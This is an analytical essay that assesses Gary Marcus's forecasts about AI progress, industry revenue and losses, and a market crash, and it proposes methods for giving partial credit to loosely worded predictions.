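A fairer comparison would compare GPT-5 with GPT-4, and GPT-4 with GPT-3, but few tests last long enough to cover all three models. The figures here come from Obsolete, which used a lower SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5 than OpenAI had announced.

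| Test | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | no score | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 9 seconds | about 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

A New Scientist journalist cited two tests to Obsolete as evidence of a slowdown. One was HumanEval, on which the score rose by 67 points with GPT-4 but by only 26 with GPT-5. However, GPT-5 could have gained at most 33 points, and it cut the failure rate by a larger factor. GPT-4 cut the rate from 100% to 33%, a factor of three, and GPT-5 cut it from 33% to 6.6%, a factor of five.

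The table exaggerates the gain on SWE-bench Verified. The 2.8% comes from a set-up that gave GPT-4 Turbo some relevant files and a single try at writing the repair. The same model solved about 22% with software that let it explore the code and run commands. GPT-5's 65% also depended on such software, so the fair comparison is roughly a tripling. Some of the apparent progress is therefore due to the conventional programs around the models, as Marcus would expect.

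The time horizon has no upper limit, which makes it the best of the three for this purpose. Epoch AI calculates that it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete read similar figures as a relative slowdown, but the second interval was five months shorter. The doubling time is

months between releases × log 2 / log(growth),

which gives 6.6 months for the first interval and 6.2 for the second. On this measure there was no slowdown at all. The second figure is probably a little flattering, since moving from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of half an hour turned out to be unusually easy for AI.

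Epoch AI also found large gains on other tests, but it had picked those tests because the earlier model did poorly on them, which was bound to favour the newer model.

### The inference that progress was stalling

In September 2025, Marcus wrote in The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I* that "GPT-5 shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". In August, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had said that "Our scaling laws still hold" and that pre-training showed no sign of diminishing returns.

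GPT-5 could not settle that dispute. That September, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably trained it with less computing power than GPT-4.5, because improving its reasoning gave better value for money. Its performance therefore can't show what a model trained with more computing power would have achieved. OpenAI's choice does fit Marcus's narrower claim that pure scaling is not the route to AGI. He thought nobody "with intellectual integrity" could still reject that claim.

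Many readers took the disappointment to mean that AI itself was slowing down, and this can be tested against later models. METR's next estimate, in November 2025, was inconclusive. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, which could mean anything from a decline to a large gain. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5, it would have been about ten and a half hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but a stall would have left the horizon near two hours.

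OpenAI's next major version, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests work with ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words in its title.

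GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work and by 9 on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost on each. But its reception was much like GPT-5's. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 极客公园, reports that eight minutes after the launch the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable, and that developers complained of instability and more hallucinations. Yet it ranked second on Artificial Analysis's overall index, with 62 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 to show no clear progress, which implies that he thinks GPT-5 did show some.

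Marcus has changed his tone more than his theory in writing about the newer models. In September 2026, he wrote that several reports suggested GPT-6 Astra was "a genuine advance". He rejected Brockman's talk of AGI, expected many problems with open-ended tasks, and noted that enthusiasts had again got early access while sceptics had not. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays in ARC-AGI-3.

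But before GPT-5's launch, Marcus had predicted that trustworthy AI would need "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core". OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and has not said whether the design is new. Marcus complained that outsiders don't know how the system works, so he can't yet count Astra as confirming his forecast.

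## Forecasts of commercial disappointment and a market collapse

After GPT-5's poor reception, Marcus repeated his forecast from two years earlier that generative AI would earn far less than investors hoped and that the boom in AI shares would end badly. He was far off on revenue, and the collapse did not come when he said it would. He did better on profits, as OpenAI still loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. The large productivity gains that enthusiasts promised have not appeared either.

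### The forecasts

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, Marcus asked in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* whether the industry could ever justify its valuations. Investors were counting on a market worth trillions of dollars, while actual revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. He thought hallucinations would drive away most paying customers. Programmers would stay because they can find and fix a model's mistakes, but he thought coding and cheap marketing copy could not support such valuations. He doubted that even OpenAI could justify its $29 billion valuation, and thought Microsoft and Nvidia shares might fall. Eleven days later, in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, he called this a bet and noted that companies were struggling to put the technology to use.

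The forecasts became bolder in the summer of 2024. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) expected generative AI to fade soon. The next day he sent Wired an essay predicting a collapse in 2025, and two days after that Marcus (2024) wrote an obituary for the bubble. By the end of the week, before the essay appeared, he wrote in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* that he had the year wrong and the collapse was only days or weeks away. He meant that investors might stop paying for the technology at the same rate and that companies worth billions might fold, not that the technology would disappear.

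His other reasons were competition and cost. In a post that Mind Matters quoted in *Another Warning That the AI Bubble Is Near Bursting…* (2024), he argued that all developers were getting similar results, so none had a "moat", or lasting advantage. He expected price wars to hold down revenue while chips stayed expensive. In spring 2025, *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come* gave a figure for the whole industry and predicted that agents would disappoint. *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?* followed the release of GPT-5 that August, and around the end of the year Marcus named 2026 as the likely year of the collapse.

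| Date | Marcus's words | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Revenue "isn't there yet, and might never come" | None | Revenue came |
| 28 July 2024 | Generative AI "will soon flame out" | "Soon" | Wrong |
| End of July 2024 | "GenAI bubble, November, 2022 - July 2024, RIP" | Already over | Wrong |
| 3 August 2024 | "days or weeks from now, not months" | Likely by the end of 2024 | Wrong |
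| 9 November 2024 | "price wars will keep revenue low"; profits "will be elusive" | None | Wrong on revenue, largely right on profits |
| Spring 2025 | "something like a $30B or $40B industry" | None | Far too low |
| August 2025 | Enthusiasm "may indeed collapse fairly quickly" once markets understand | None | Untestable |
| Around the end of 2025 | 2026 is likely the year "it all falls apart" | End of 2026 | Has not happened, with under four weeks left |

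Marcus often conflated predictions of low revenue, low profits, low business adoption, falling prices and a crash in share prices. Any one of these can come true without the others. A price war, for example, hurts sellers but usually increases use.

### Revenue

Marcus hedged his estimate of a $30 billion or $40 billion industry with "may ultimately", but two companies have already far exceeded it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025. OpenAI told investors that its revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Together the two companies took in $27 billion in three months, an annual rate of $108 billion.

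In 2023 Marcus conceded that revenue could grow a thousandfold from the hundreds of millions, though he called this "mighty speculative". It has since grown at least a hundredfold. He also wrote that if hallucinations weren't fixable, generative AI probably wouldn't make a trillion dollars a year. The two companies together make about a tenth of that, so this forecast still stands.

Marcus was right that programmers would be the most enthusiastic customers. Coding tools won Anthropic its lead among corporate customers, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. But he wrongly assumed that the market for work with easily checked mistakes was small. A company will pay a great deal for a model that is often wrong if its programmers can run the code and see whether it works. Models also became more reliable and able to do much longer jobs, so the product customers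 bought in 2026 was very different from the one he had described.

Anthropic's revenue could still prove fragile. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that five customers accounted for about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic.

OpenAI's growth has already stalled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company's "run rate" was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20% below its target. A run rate is an informal figure that extends the revenue of a short period, such as a month, over a year. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Its actual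 third-quarter revenue works out to only $40 billion a year.

### Profits and losses

A company can have very high revenue and very large losses at the same time, because profit depends on the difference between revenue and costs. The operating margin expresses that difference as a share of revenue:

operating margin = (revenue − costs) / revenue.

OpenAI's operating margin, excluding share-based pay, improved from −150% in the second quarter of 2026 to −109% in the third, but its loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so OpenAI lost less per dollar of sales but more in total, which supports both optimistic and pessimistic readings.

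The figures for the third quarter look like this once pay in shares is included.

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating costs | $23.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $2.35 | $1.03 |

In spring 2025 Marcus suggested that running the industry could cost two or three times its revenue. That describes OpenAI well but not Anthropic, and the two together spent about $1.50 for each dollar they earned. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan reports that it returned to a loss mainly because it had to rent extra computing power at short notice, which costs more than long-term supply. It also recorded $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and share-based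 pay, its profit was 15% of revenue.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of this came from notes that investors can convert into shares. If a company borrows $1 billion through such notes and its value then rises so much that the promised shares are worth $10 billion, it must record the extra $9 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. Most of Anthropic's reported loss therefore came from investors valuing it more highly. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

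OpenAI's losses are harder to dismiss. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year. OpenAI has cut the target for its current fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the present rate of spending.

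Whether Marcus was right about long-run profits depends on whether a company can stop training new models and still keep its customers. If it could live off its existing models, today's losses would be an investment it could stop making at any time. But if customers leave as soon as a rival has something better, it has to keep training just to maintain its revenue. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company needs to keep growing quickly to afford it.

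### Prices and competition

Marcus expected language models to become "virtually free" and revenue to stay low as a result. He was right about the price pressure but wrong about revenue, which can grow despite lower prices if use rises enough. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so price cuts cancelled only about a tenth of the growth from higher use.

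He has a stronger case about the missing moat. OpenAI created the market, but its lead was never secure if one disappointing release could stall its growth. Its revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, helped by demand for its newer models, and then stopped growing, partly because testers disliked GPT-6.2. 虎嗅网 puts GPT-6.2's share of spending on API access, which lets customers build a model into their own software, at 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Forlini also reports that one of Google's new models is taking customers and that Amazon's free-to-download Ergo has started well.

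However, weak moats do not have to leave every developer with low revenue, as Marcus supposed they would. Anthropic entered the market after OpenAI and now has 1.7 times its quarterly revenue. Easy switching helped the company with the more popular product take customers from the other. But it also makes both companies' profits less certain, because either can lose its customers to the next good model.

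### Adoption and productivity

Early surveys gave Marcus some support. In August 2023 he cited one by S&P Global in which nearly 70% of respondents had at least one AI project in production, but only 28% had reached enterprise scale. Two years later, an MIT survey attracted much more attention by finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had failed. In *'It's almost tragic'*, Lichtenberg (2025) described this finding as putting a number on a widespread feeling.

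Language models can be widely adopted even if most pilots fail, because a company can try many uses and keep the few that work. If each pilot has an independent 5% chance of success, a company that runs 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). Employees may also use chatbots every day without any official project.

Customer spending is better evidence, because customers can cancel. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in early December 2026. Greg Brockman said that OpenAI's business with companies doubled in the third quarter and now brings in more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Marcus's forecast that customers would become discouraged was therefore wrong, although many of the individual projects did fail.

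He was more accurate about the wider economy. In spring 2025 he wrote that the promised big jumps in productivity "simply haven't emerged", and in late 2026 the economist Jason Furman still found the gains from AI small and open to dispute.

The lack of a clear gain in productivity counts against the transformation that enthusiasts promised, but not against a product that is profitable for its customers and still small compared with the economy. Suppose that all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers were American, and that every dollar they spent saved them two dollars of labour. At the third-quarter rate of spending, the net gain would be about $108 billion a year, or roughly a third of one percent of US GDP. Productivity growth varies by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons.

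### Share prices

The August 2024 forecast failed before its deadline. That October, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, more than five times the $29 billion valuation that Marcus had doubted a year earlier. He also thought Nvidia's shares might fall, but the company's quarterly revenue has grown many times over from $13.5 billion in the quarter before his first essay. That growth reflects spending by companies that are building data centres, and it doesn't show whether they will earn the money back.

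Marcus's forecast for 2026 looked more accurate for a few weeks. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5%. The hundred largest companies on the exchange lost $2.5 trillion in value, and Nvidia's shares fell 9%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Marcus (2026) wrote that day that the bubble "may finally have popped".

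The Democratic Party had just won the midterm elections, and the immediate cause of the fall was investors' fear that new governors and a new Congress would hold up the construction of data centres. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) gives the same explanation. Marcus had forecast that investors would lose faith when they understood that language models are unreliable, but the election gave them no new evidence of that. The Straits Times also mentions higher interest rates and existing doubts about whether the enormous spending on AI would pay off. Doubts about that spending had been one of Marcus's reasons since 2023.

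The damage was worst among companies that borrow heavily to rent out computing power. CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the best known, had lost at least half their value since the Nasdaq's record on 6 October. Insuring CoreWeave's debt for a year came to cost about 12.7% of the sum insured. On the usual assumption that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, this price implies a default risk of about 21% a year (12.7% / 0.6). The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge for taking on the risk. Marcus had warned in 2024 that "a lot of people may lose their shirts", and some of these companies' shareholders have since taken heavy losses.

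Two weeks after the fall, Anthropic carried out the largest initial public offering on record, which a collapsing market would not have funded. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the offering raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, slightly less than expected. Forlini reports that the shares were trading 45% above the offer price on 4 December.

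Nvidia's shares fell another 8% on 4 December. Forlini attributes this partly to the report about OpenAI's revenue, which fits Marcus's argument, and partly to a Senate hearing the day before with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia investigates after CEO admits affair linked to spy reports*, the company's board had opened an inquiry after Huang admitted to a relationship with a former executive of another company whom reports linked to Chinese spying. This had nothing to do with whether language models work, and Marcus wrote that none of it had been on his "bingo card".

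He had suggested September 2025 as the peak, but the Nasdaq set its record more than a year later, so he was wrong about the timing whatever happens in the rest of December.

### Crash forecasts without a date

Most of Marcus's market claims had no deadline, and a forecast of a crash that never expires can't be proved wrong. If nothing has happened yet, the forecaster can always say that it is still to come. Such a forecast is also very likely to come true eventually, because share prices fall sharply from time to time for many reasons. If there is a 15% chance of a large fall in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one within ten years is

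1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%.

Someone who knows nothing about AI could therefore predict a crash and expect to be right four times out of five within a decade.

The date also matters to anyone who acts on the forecast. If a share rises to five times its price after a warning, it must fall by 80% to return to where it started. An investor who sold at the warning could therefore have done better by holding the share, even if the predicted crash came.

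In August 2025, Marcus gave a good reason for leaving out the date, writing that share prices depend on "unpredictable crowd psychology" as well as on technical and economic facts. A critic who understands language models well may still not know when investors will change their minds. For the same reason, a market crash is weak evidence about the technology. Shares in a useful product can be overpriced, as many internet shares were in 2000, and investors can keep paying for a poor product for years.

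## How to give partial credit to a loosely worded prediction

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. He later counted all seven as correct and asked Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, for a critique. Habryka gave him 3.25 out of 7. They mostly agreed about what had happened in 2024 but disagreed about what the predictions meant, since a forecast of a few words is easy to read in different ways.

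### A procedure

A reader can score a prediction like these in seven steps.

1. Find the original wording and its date, because later summaries drift.
2. Split it into separate claims. Marcus predicted for 2025 that AI's power consumption would rise, that it would remain a major problem, and that few companies would be open about it. Any of these could have come true without the others.
3. Write down the strictest and the loosest reading that a fair person would accept. Marcus expected driverless cars in 2025 to operate "mainly in the West", which could mean the western United States or Western countries in general.
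4. Set a deadline. If the text has none, choose one that suits the argument and say that it is your choice.
5. Estimate what probability a neutral forecaster would have given the claim at the time.
6. Judge the outcome under both readings.
7. Report the range of scores instead of a single number.

Partial credit depends on a prediction's original wording, which later retellings can change. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, Marcus (2025) recalled predicting in March 2024 that "getting to a GPT-5 level would be hard". The original wording was "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". That is a riskier claim, since a big enough advance of any kind that year could refute it.

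People who bet on a prediction have to do the third and fourth steps in advance. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) agreed that a crash by the end of 2026 would require at least two of three things: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought the chance of a crash was more than one in six. The winner should be clear under these terms, but precise terms can also miss what people meant, since share prices could have halved without meeting any of the criteria.

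A good judge for the sixth step is harder to find. The creator of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* called Marcus's scoring of his own 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable" and did not want forecasters to grade themselves. A language model would be an odd judge of whether language models still make errors, and traders who vote on an outcome have a stake in it, even if only in play money. The creator chose to go by general consensus and promised not to bet. Some forecasters do grade themselves strictly. According to *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, the team that writes the annual State of AI Report gave itself 5 out of 10 when it could plausibly have claimed 7.

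### The seven predictions for 2024

Habryka used an inversion test. He stated the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted the year better.

| Prediction | Opposite version | Marcus's score | Habryka's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | Fewer than 7 or more than 10 | 1 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 1 | 0 |
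| Price wars | Companies don't often have to cut prices to compete | 1 | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | Leading companies can earn a lot without worrying about rivals | 1 | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | A robust solution | 1 | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost no adoption, or some of the fastest in US history | 1 | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Very low or very high profits, or a very different number of companies sharing them | 1 | 0.1 |
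| Total | | 7 | 3.25 |

Habryka counted about 20 models trained with as much computing power as GPT-4, so he marked Marcus's first prediction as more wrong than right. A user of the social network Nostr, lhl, also checked the list and marked the prediction right, naming models from nine companies besides OpenAI. If Marcus meant companies, as the phrase "split 7–10 ways" suggests, he was close. Marcus complained that Habryka had ignored how surprising the number was in early 2024. One reader replied that the number had looked low to people who followed Nvidia's production plans, and that "7 or more" would have earned Marcus the point.

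People disagreed most sharply about the second prediction. Habryka gave Marcus no credit for it because he thought reasoning models were the biggest advance since roughly the Transformer, the network design behind all these models. lhl agreed, citing o3's test results. Marcus acknowledged only a "possible asterisk" for o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. He told Habryka that he had explicitly used GPT-5 as the yardstick, that practically everyone had expected it, and that he deserved credit for saying it would not come. He has a point, but OpenAI could have made the prediction look wrong by calling one of its reasoning models GPT-5.

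A reader suggested a better wording, that larger pre-training would not put any model released in 2024 as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-3. That prediction would have been fairly clearly right. The same reader added that few people he knew would have disagreed with it.

The evidence on prices was mixed. By lhl's figures, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at launch, while its successor GPT-4o cost $4.40 at the end of 2024, 88% less. But o1-preview still cost $26.25, so lhl gave the prediction half a point. Habryka also noticed the high prices of the top models but accepted the prediction as true enough.

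Marcus's other writing helps clarify what he meant by "moat". *It's been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations* describes OpenAI as having come first, with many others catching up, so he seems to have meant a technical lead. Habryka judged the prediction mostly correct, though he noted that the same few companies had stayed in front for years. lhl gave it half credit because money, distribution and computing power still protected the leaders.

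Nobody disputed the prediction about hallucinations.

"Modest lasting corporate adoption" can mean that adoption will be modest and will last, or that only a modest amount of it will last. Habryka took it the first way and called it extremely false, because nearly every company was trying to add AI to its products. Marcus answered that trying something out is not adopting it. A reader cited surveys in which companies' use of AI grew by more than 70% a year, but growth rates don't show how widely AI is used. If the share of companies using AI rises from 4% to 7%, it has grown by 75%, but 93% of companies still don't use it.

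In judging the prediction of modest profits, Habryka counted Nvidia, which was making a fortune. Marcus had excluded chip makers when he scored himself, and one reader agreed that he had clearly not meant hardware suppliers. But most of the remaining companies were losing money, as Marcus himself pointed out, so on a literal reading the prediction failed because it was too optimistic.

Only the prediction about hallucinations came true on the strictest fair readings, but all seven did on the loosest, so a fair total could be anywhere from 1 to 7. Habryka thought one could argue for 4 and, at a stretch, for 5. Scorers can also reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual predictions. For example, Habryka gave the first four 2.15 points and lhl gave them 2, although they disagreed about three of the four.

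The inversion test is good at exposing predictions that seem right only because nobody has asked what would have made them wrong. But the scorer chooses the opposite prediction, and a more extreme opposite makes the original look better. Exactly one of the two should be true, yet in some of Habryka's pairs both could easily have been false. Adoption could have been quick without being among the fastest in American history, and a company could have had a useful lead while still worrying about its rivals. The test also ignores difficulty. It gives a full point for predicting that nobody would solve hallucinations within ten months, when few informed people expected anyone to.

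### A score that rewards risk

A fairer score compares the critic's probability, p, with the probability q that a neutral forecaster would have given the same claim:

score = log₂(p / q) if the claim came true,

score = log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q)) if it did not.

If p and q are equal, the score is zero whatever happens, because the critic has added nothing to what people already believed. A score of +1 means the critic gave the actual outcome twice the neutral probability, and −1 means the critic gave it half the neutral probability. The values in this table are illustrative.

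| Critic's probability p | Neutral probability q | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.22 | −0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | +1.58 | −2.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.58 | −2.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.17 | −1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | +0.06 | −2.32 |

For a critic who is 90% sure, a correct claim earns nine times as much credit when neutral forecasters gave it a 30% chance as when they gave it 80%. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the penalty for being wrong by more than it increases the reward for being right. In the bottom row, one wrong claim cancels the credit from 39 correct ones.

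Exaggeration lowers a critic's expected score under this formula. Suppose a critic agrees with the neutral estimate of 60% but announces 90%. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.58 − 0.4 × 2.00, or about −0.45, whereas announcing 60% would score zero.

It is often hard to find p and q, because critics seldom state probabilities and neutral forecasters have seldom considered the same claim. Both numbers exist for some predictions, such as Brundage's 2024 bet. Its odds imply that he was at least 91% sure of winning, while forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17% chance. He will score at least +2.4 if he wins, far more than any correct claim in the table, and −3.2 or worse if he loses.

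Public forecasts are also available for Marcus's second prediction for 2024. Readers of Habryka's review found that a prediction market in January 2024 gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would arrive before the end of the year, and that by May the typical forecast was December. So the neutral probability of no GPT-5 in 2024 was between about 24% and 50% when Marcus wrote. If he was 80% sure, he scores between +0.7 and +1.7 on the loose reading. His score should probably be near the lower figure, because he had also allowed for a disappointing GPT-5. On the strict reading, that there would be no massive advance of any kind, he was wrong, and he scores −1.3 with a neutral probability of 50%.

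This range is wide, but it is more informative than either Marcus's full point or Habryka's zero. It also supports Marcus's complaint, because correctly doubting a release that most people expected deserved some credit.

### A sample from the 25 predictions for 2025

Marcus improved his method at the start of 2025 by sorting 25 new predictions into high, medium and low confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct but didn't name the exception. If "high confidence" means about 95%, his calibration was excellent, because these predictions came true about as often as he expected. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing more than other people, for example by predicting every day that the sun will rise.

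| Prediction for 2025 | Marcus's confidence | Strictest reading | Loosest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | High | Right | Right |
| No system solves more than 4 of the 10 tasks in the Brundage bet | High | Right | Right |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | High | Right | Right |
| Agents far from reliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases" | High | Wrong, if coding is not narrow | Right |
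| Neurosymbolic AI becomes much more prominent | Medium | Wrong, if it needs built-in knowledge | Right, if coding agents count |
| Valuations of major AI companies "could well" start to fall | Medium | Wrong | Wrong |
| A large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important part | Low | Wrong, if most of the attacks have to succeed | Right |

Many of the high-confidence predictions were very safe. Three of them would have failed only if hallucinations, reasoning mistakes and copyright lawsuits had all stopped within the year. One of Marcus's readers, who was worried about unemployment, pointed out that replacing 5 to 10% of workers in a single year would be a massive change. Another reader rewrote parts of Marcus's list as an enthusiast might, turning the prediction of no AGI in 2025 into a promise that it could arrive as soon as 2026. A correct prediction does little to support the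 pessimist's view if an optimist could have made the same one.

Marcus's prediction of "no AGI" contradicted Musk, who had predicted AGI by the end of 2025. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, traders gave a weaker form of AGI a 29% chance, which implies a 71% chance that it would not arrive. If Marcus was 97% sure of his prediction, he scores +0.45 against that market. But he was predicting the absence of full AGI, which was more likely than the absence of weak AGI. Against a neutral estimate of 95%, he scores only +0.03. When he repeated the prediction for 2026, Marcus himself wrote that it would no longer surprise many people.

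The prediction about agents was more useful, because some executives had promised a revolution in work that year. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* reports that no other kind of work got an equivalent to coding agents, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent once spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Marcus was therefore right about work other than programming, but programming is too large an occupation to call a very narrow use case.

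His low-confidence prediction about a cyberattack may deserve the most credit of the seven, although he left it out of his count. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. If "may well" meant 50% and a neutral forecaster would have said 30%, he scores +0.74 on the loose reading.

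Two items show why predictions with several parts need to be split. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus reports making three predictions about o3 before OpenAI's demonstration, including that people would be amazed and that the public would not be able to try the model. These three count as one of the 17 items. The other item is a medium-confidence prediction that no company would have a technical moat, that Chinese and American models would converge, and that some European systems would catch up. The first two parts did fairly well, but the part about Europe is much harder to defend.

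Even a well-worded list can't prevent every argument. On Manifold's market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, one trader asked whether a model with added checking programs would still count as a language model, and another doubted there would ever be a clear moment when everyone agreed the problem was solved. Naming a test and a maximum error rate would have answered the second trader.

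### Scoring 2,218 claims with language models

Seven or even 25 predictions are a small part of what Marcus has written, and his choice of which ones to review may make his record look better than it is. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) extracted 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022 and scored them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026.

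Two language models judged the claims. Claude marked each one from its own judgement. As a cautious cross-check, ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes and compared these with documents from the AI companies. The project then reconciled the two sets of results. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that the evidence could settle. He did best on specific technical faults, especially security weaknesses, and worst on predictions of a market collapse and on deep learning hitting a wall. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, davegoldblatt reported that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucination and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about a bubble.

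The broad pattern is believable because it agrees with the case-by-case record. The percentages are much less trustworthy, because no person checked the verdicts and Claude stored them without reasons or sources. A language model also judged claims about the faults of language models, including some made by the company that built it. On frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded that there was no good answer to this circularity and that the data were closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

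A larger problem is deciding what counts as a claim. One entry marked as supported is that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Another is that the general public hasn't quite realised what is not possible yet. Many entries describe the present or state an opinion rather than predict anything, yet each counts as much as a forecast that an industry will collapse. Repetition makes this worse, because a writer who says a hundred times that language models hallucinate has not made a hundred independent forecasts.

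One critic in the discussion on frontpage complained that Marcus uses obvious truths about errors to support much bolder conclusions, and that a simple average hides this. Another suggested linking claims into chains of argument, so that a true premise would get less credit when its conclusion turned out false. That would be worth doing, but someone would have to decide which claims support which.

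The dataset could still become useful if someone grouped the repeated claims, dropped those that are not forecasts and estimated q for the rest. The formula would then stop safe claims from outweighing bold ones. A person could also check a random sample of 100 verdicts, which would measure the judges' accuracy to within about ten percentage points.

### Dan Luu's review of Ed Zitron

Checking predictions by hand gives readers more to dispute. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes angrily about the finances of the AI industry. Unlike Marcus, Zitron has also said repeatedly that the models have stopped improving. He is not a symbolic critic, so his record is not evidence for or against explicit rules and structured models.

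Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the original posts. He removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nothing could refute, or that were almost bound to come true. Nearly all the rest were wrong. Zitron said in 2024 that Meta was dying, but its revenue grew by 22% that year and again the next. He also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million.

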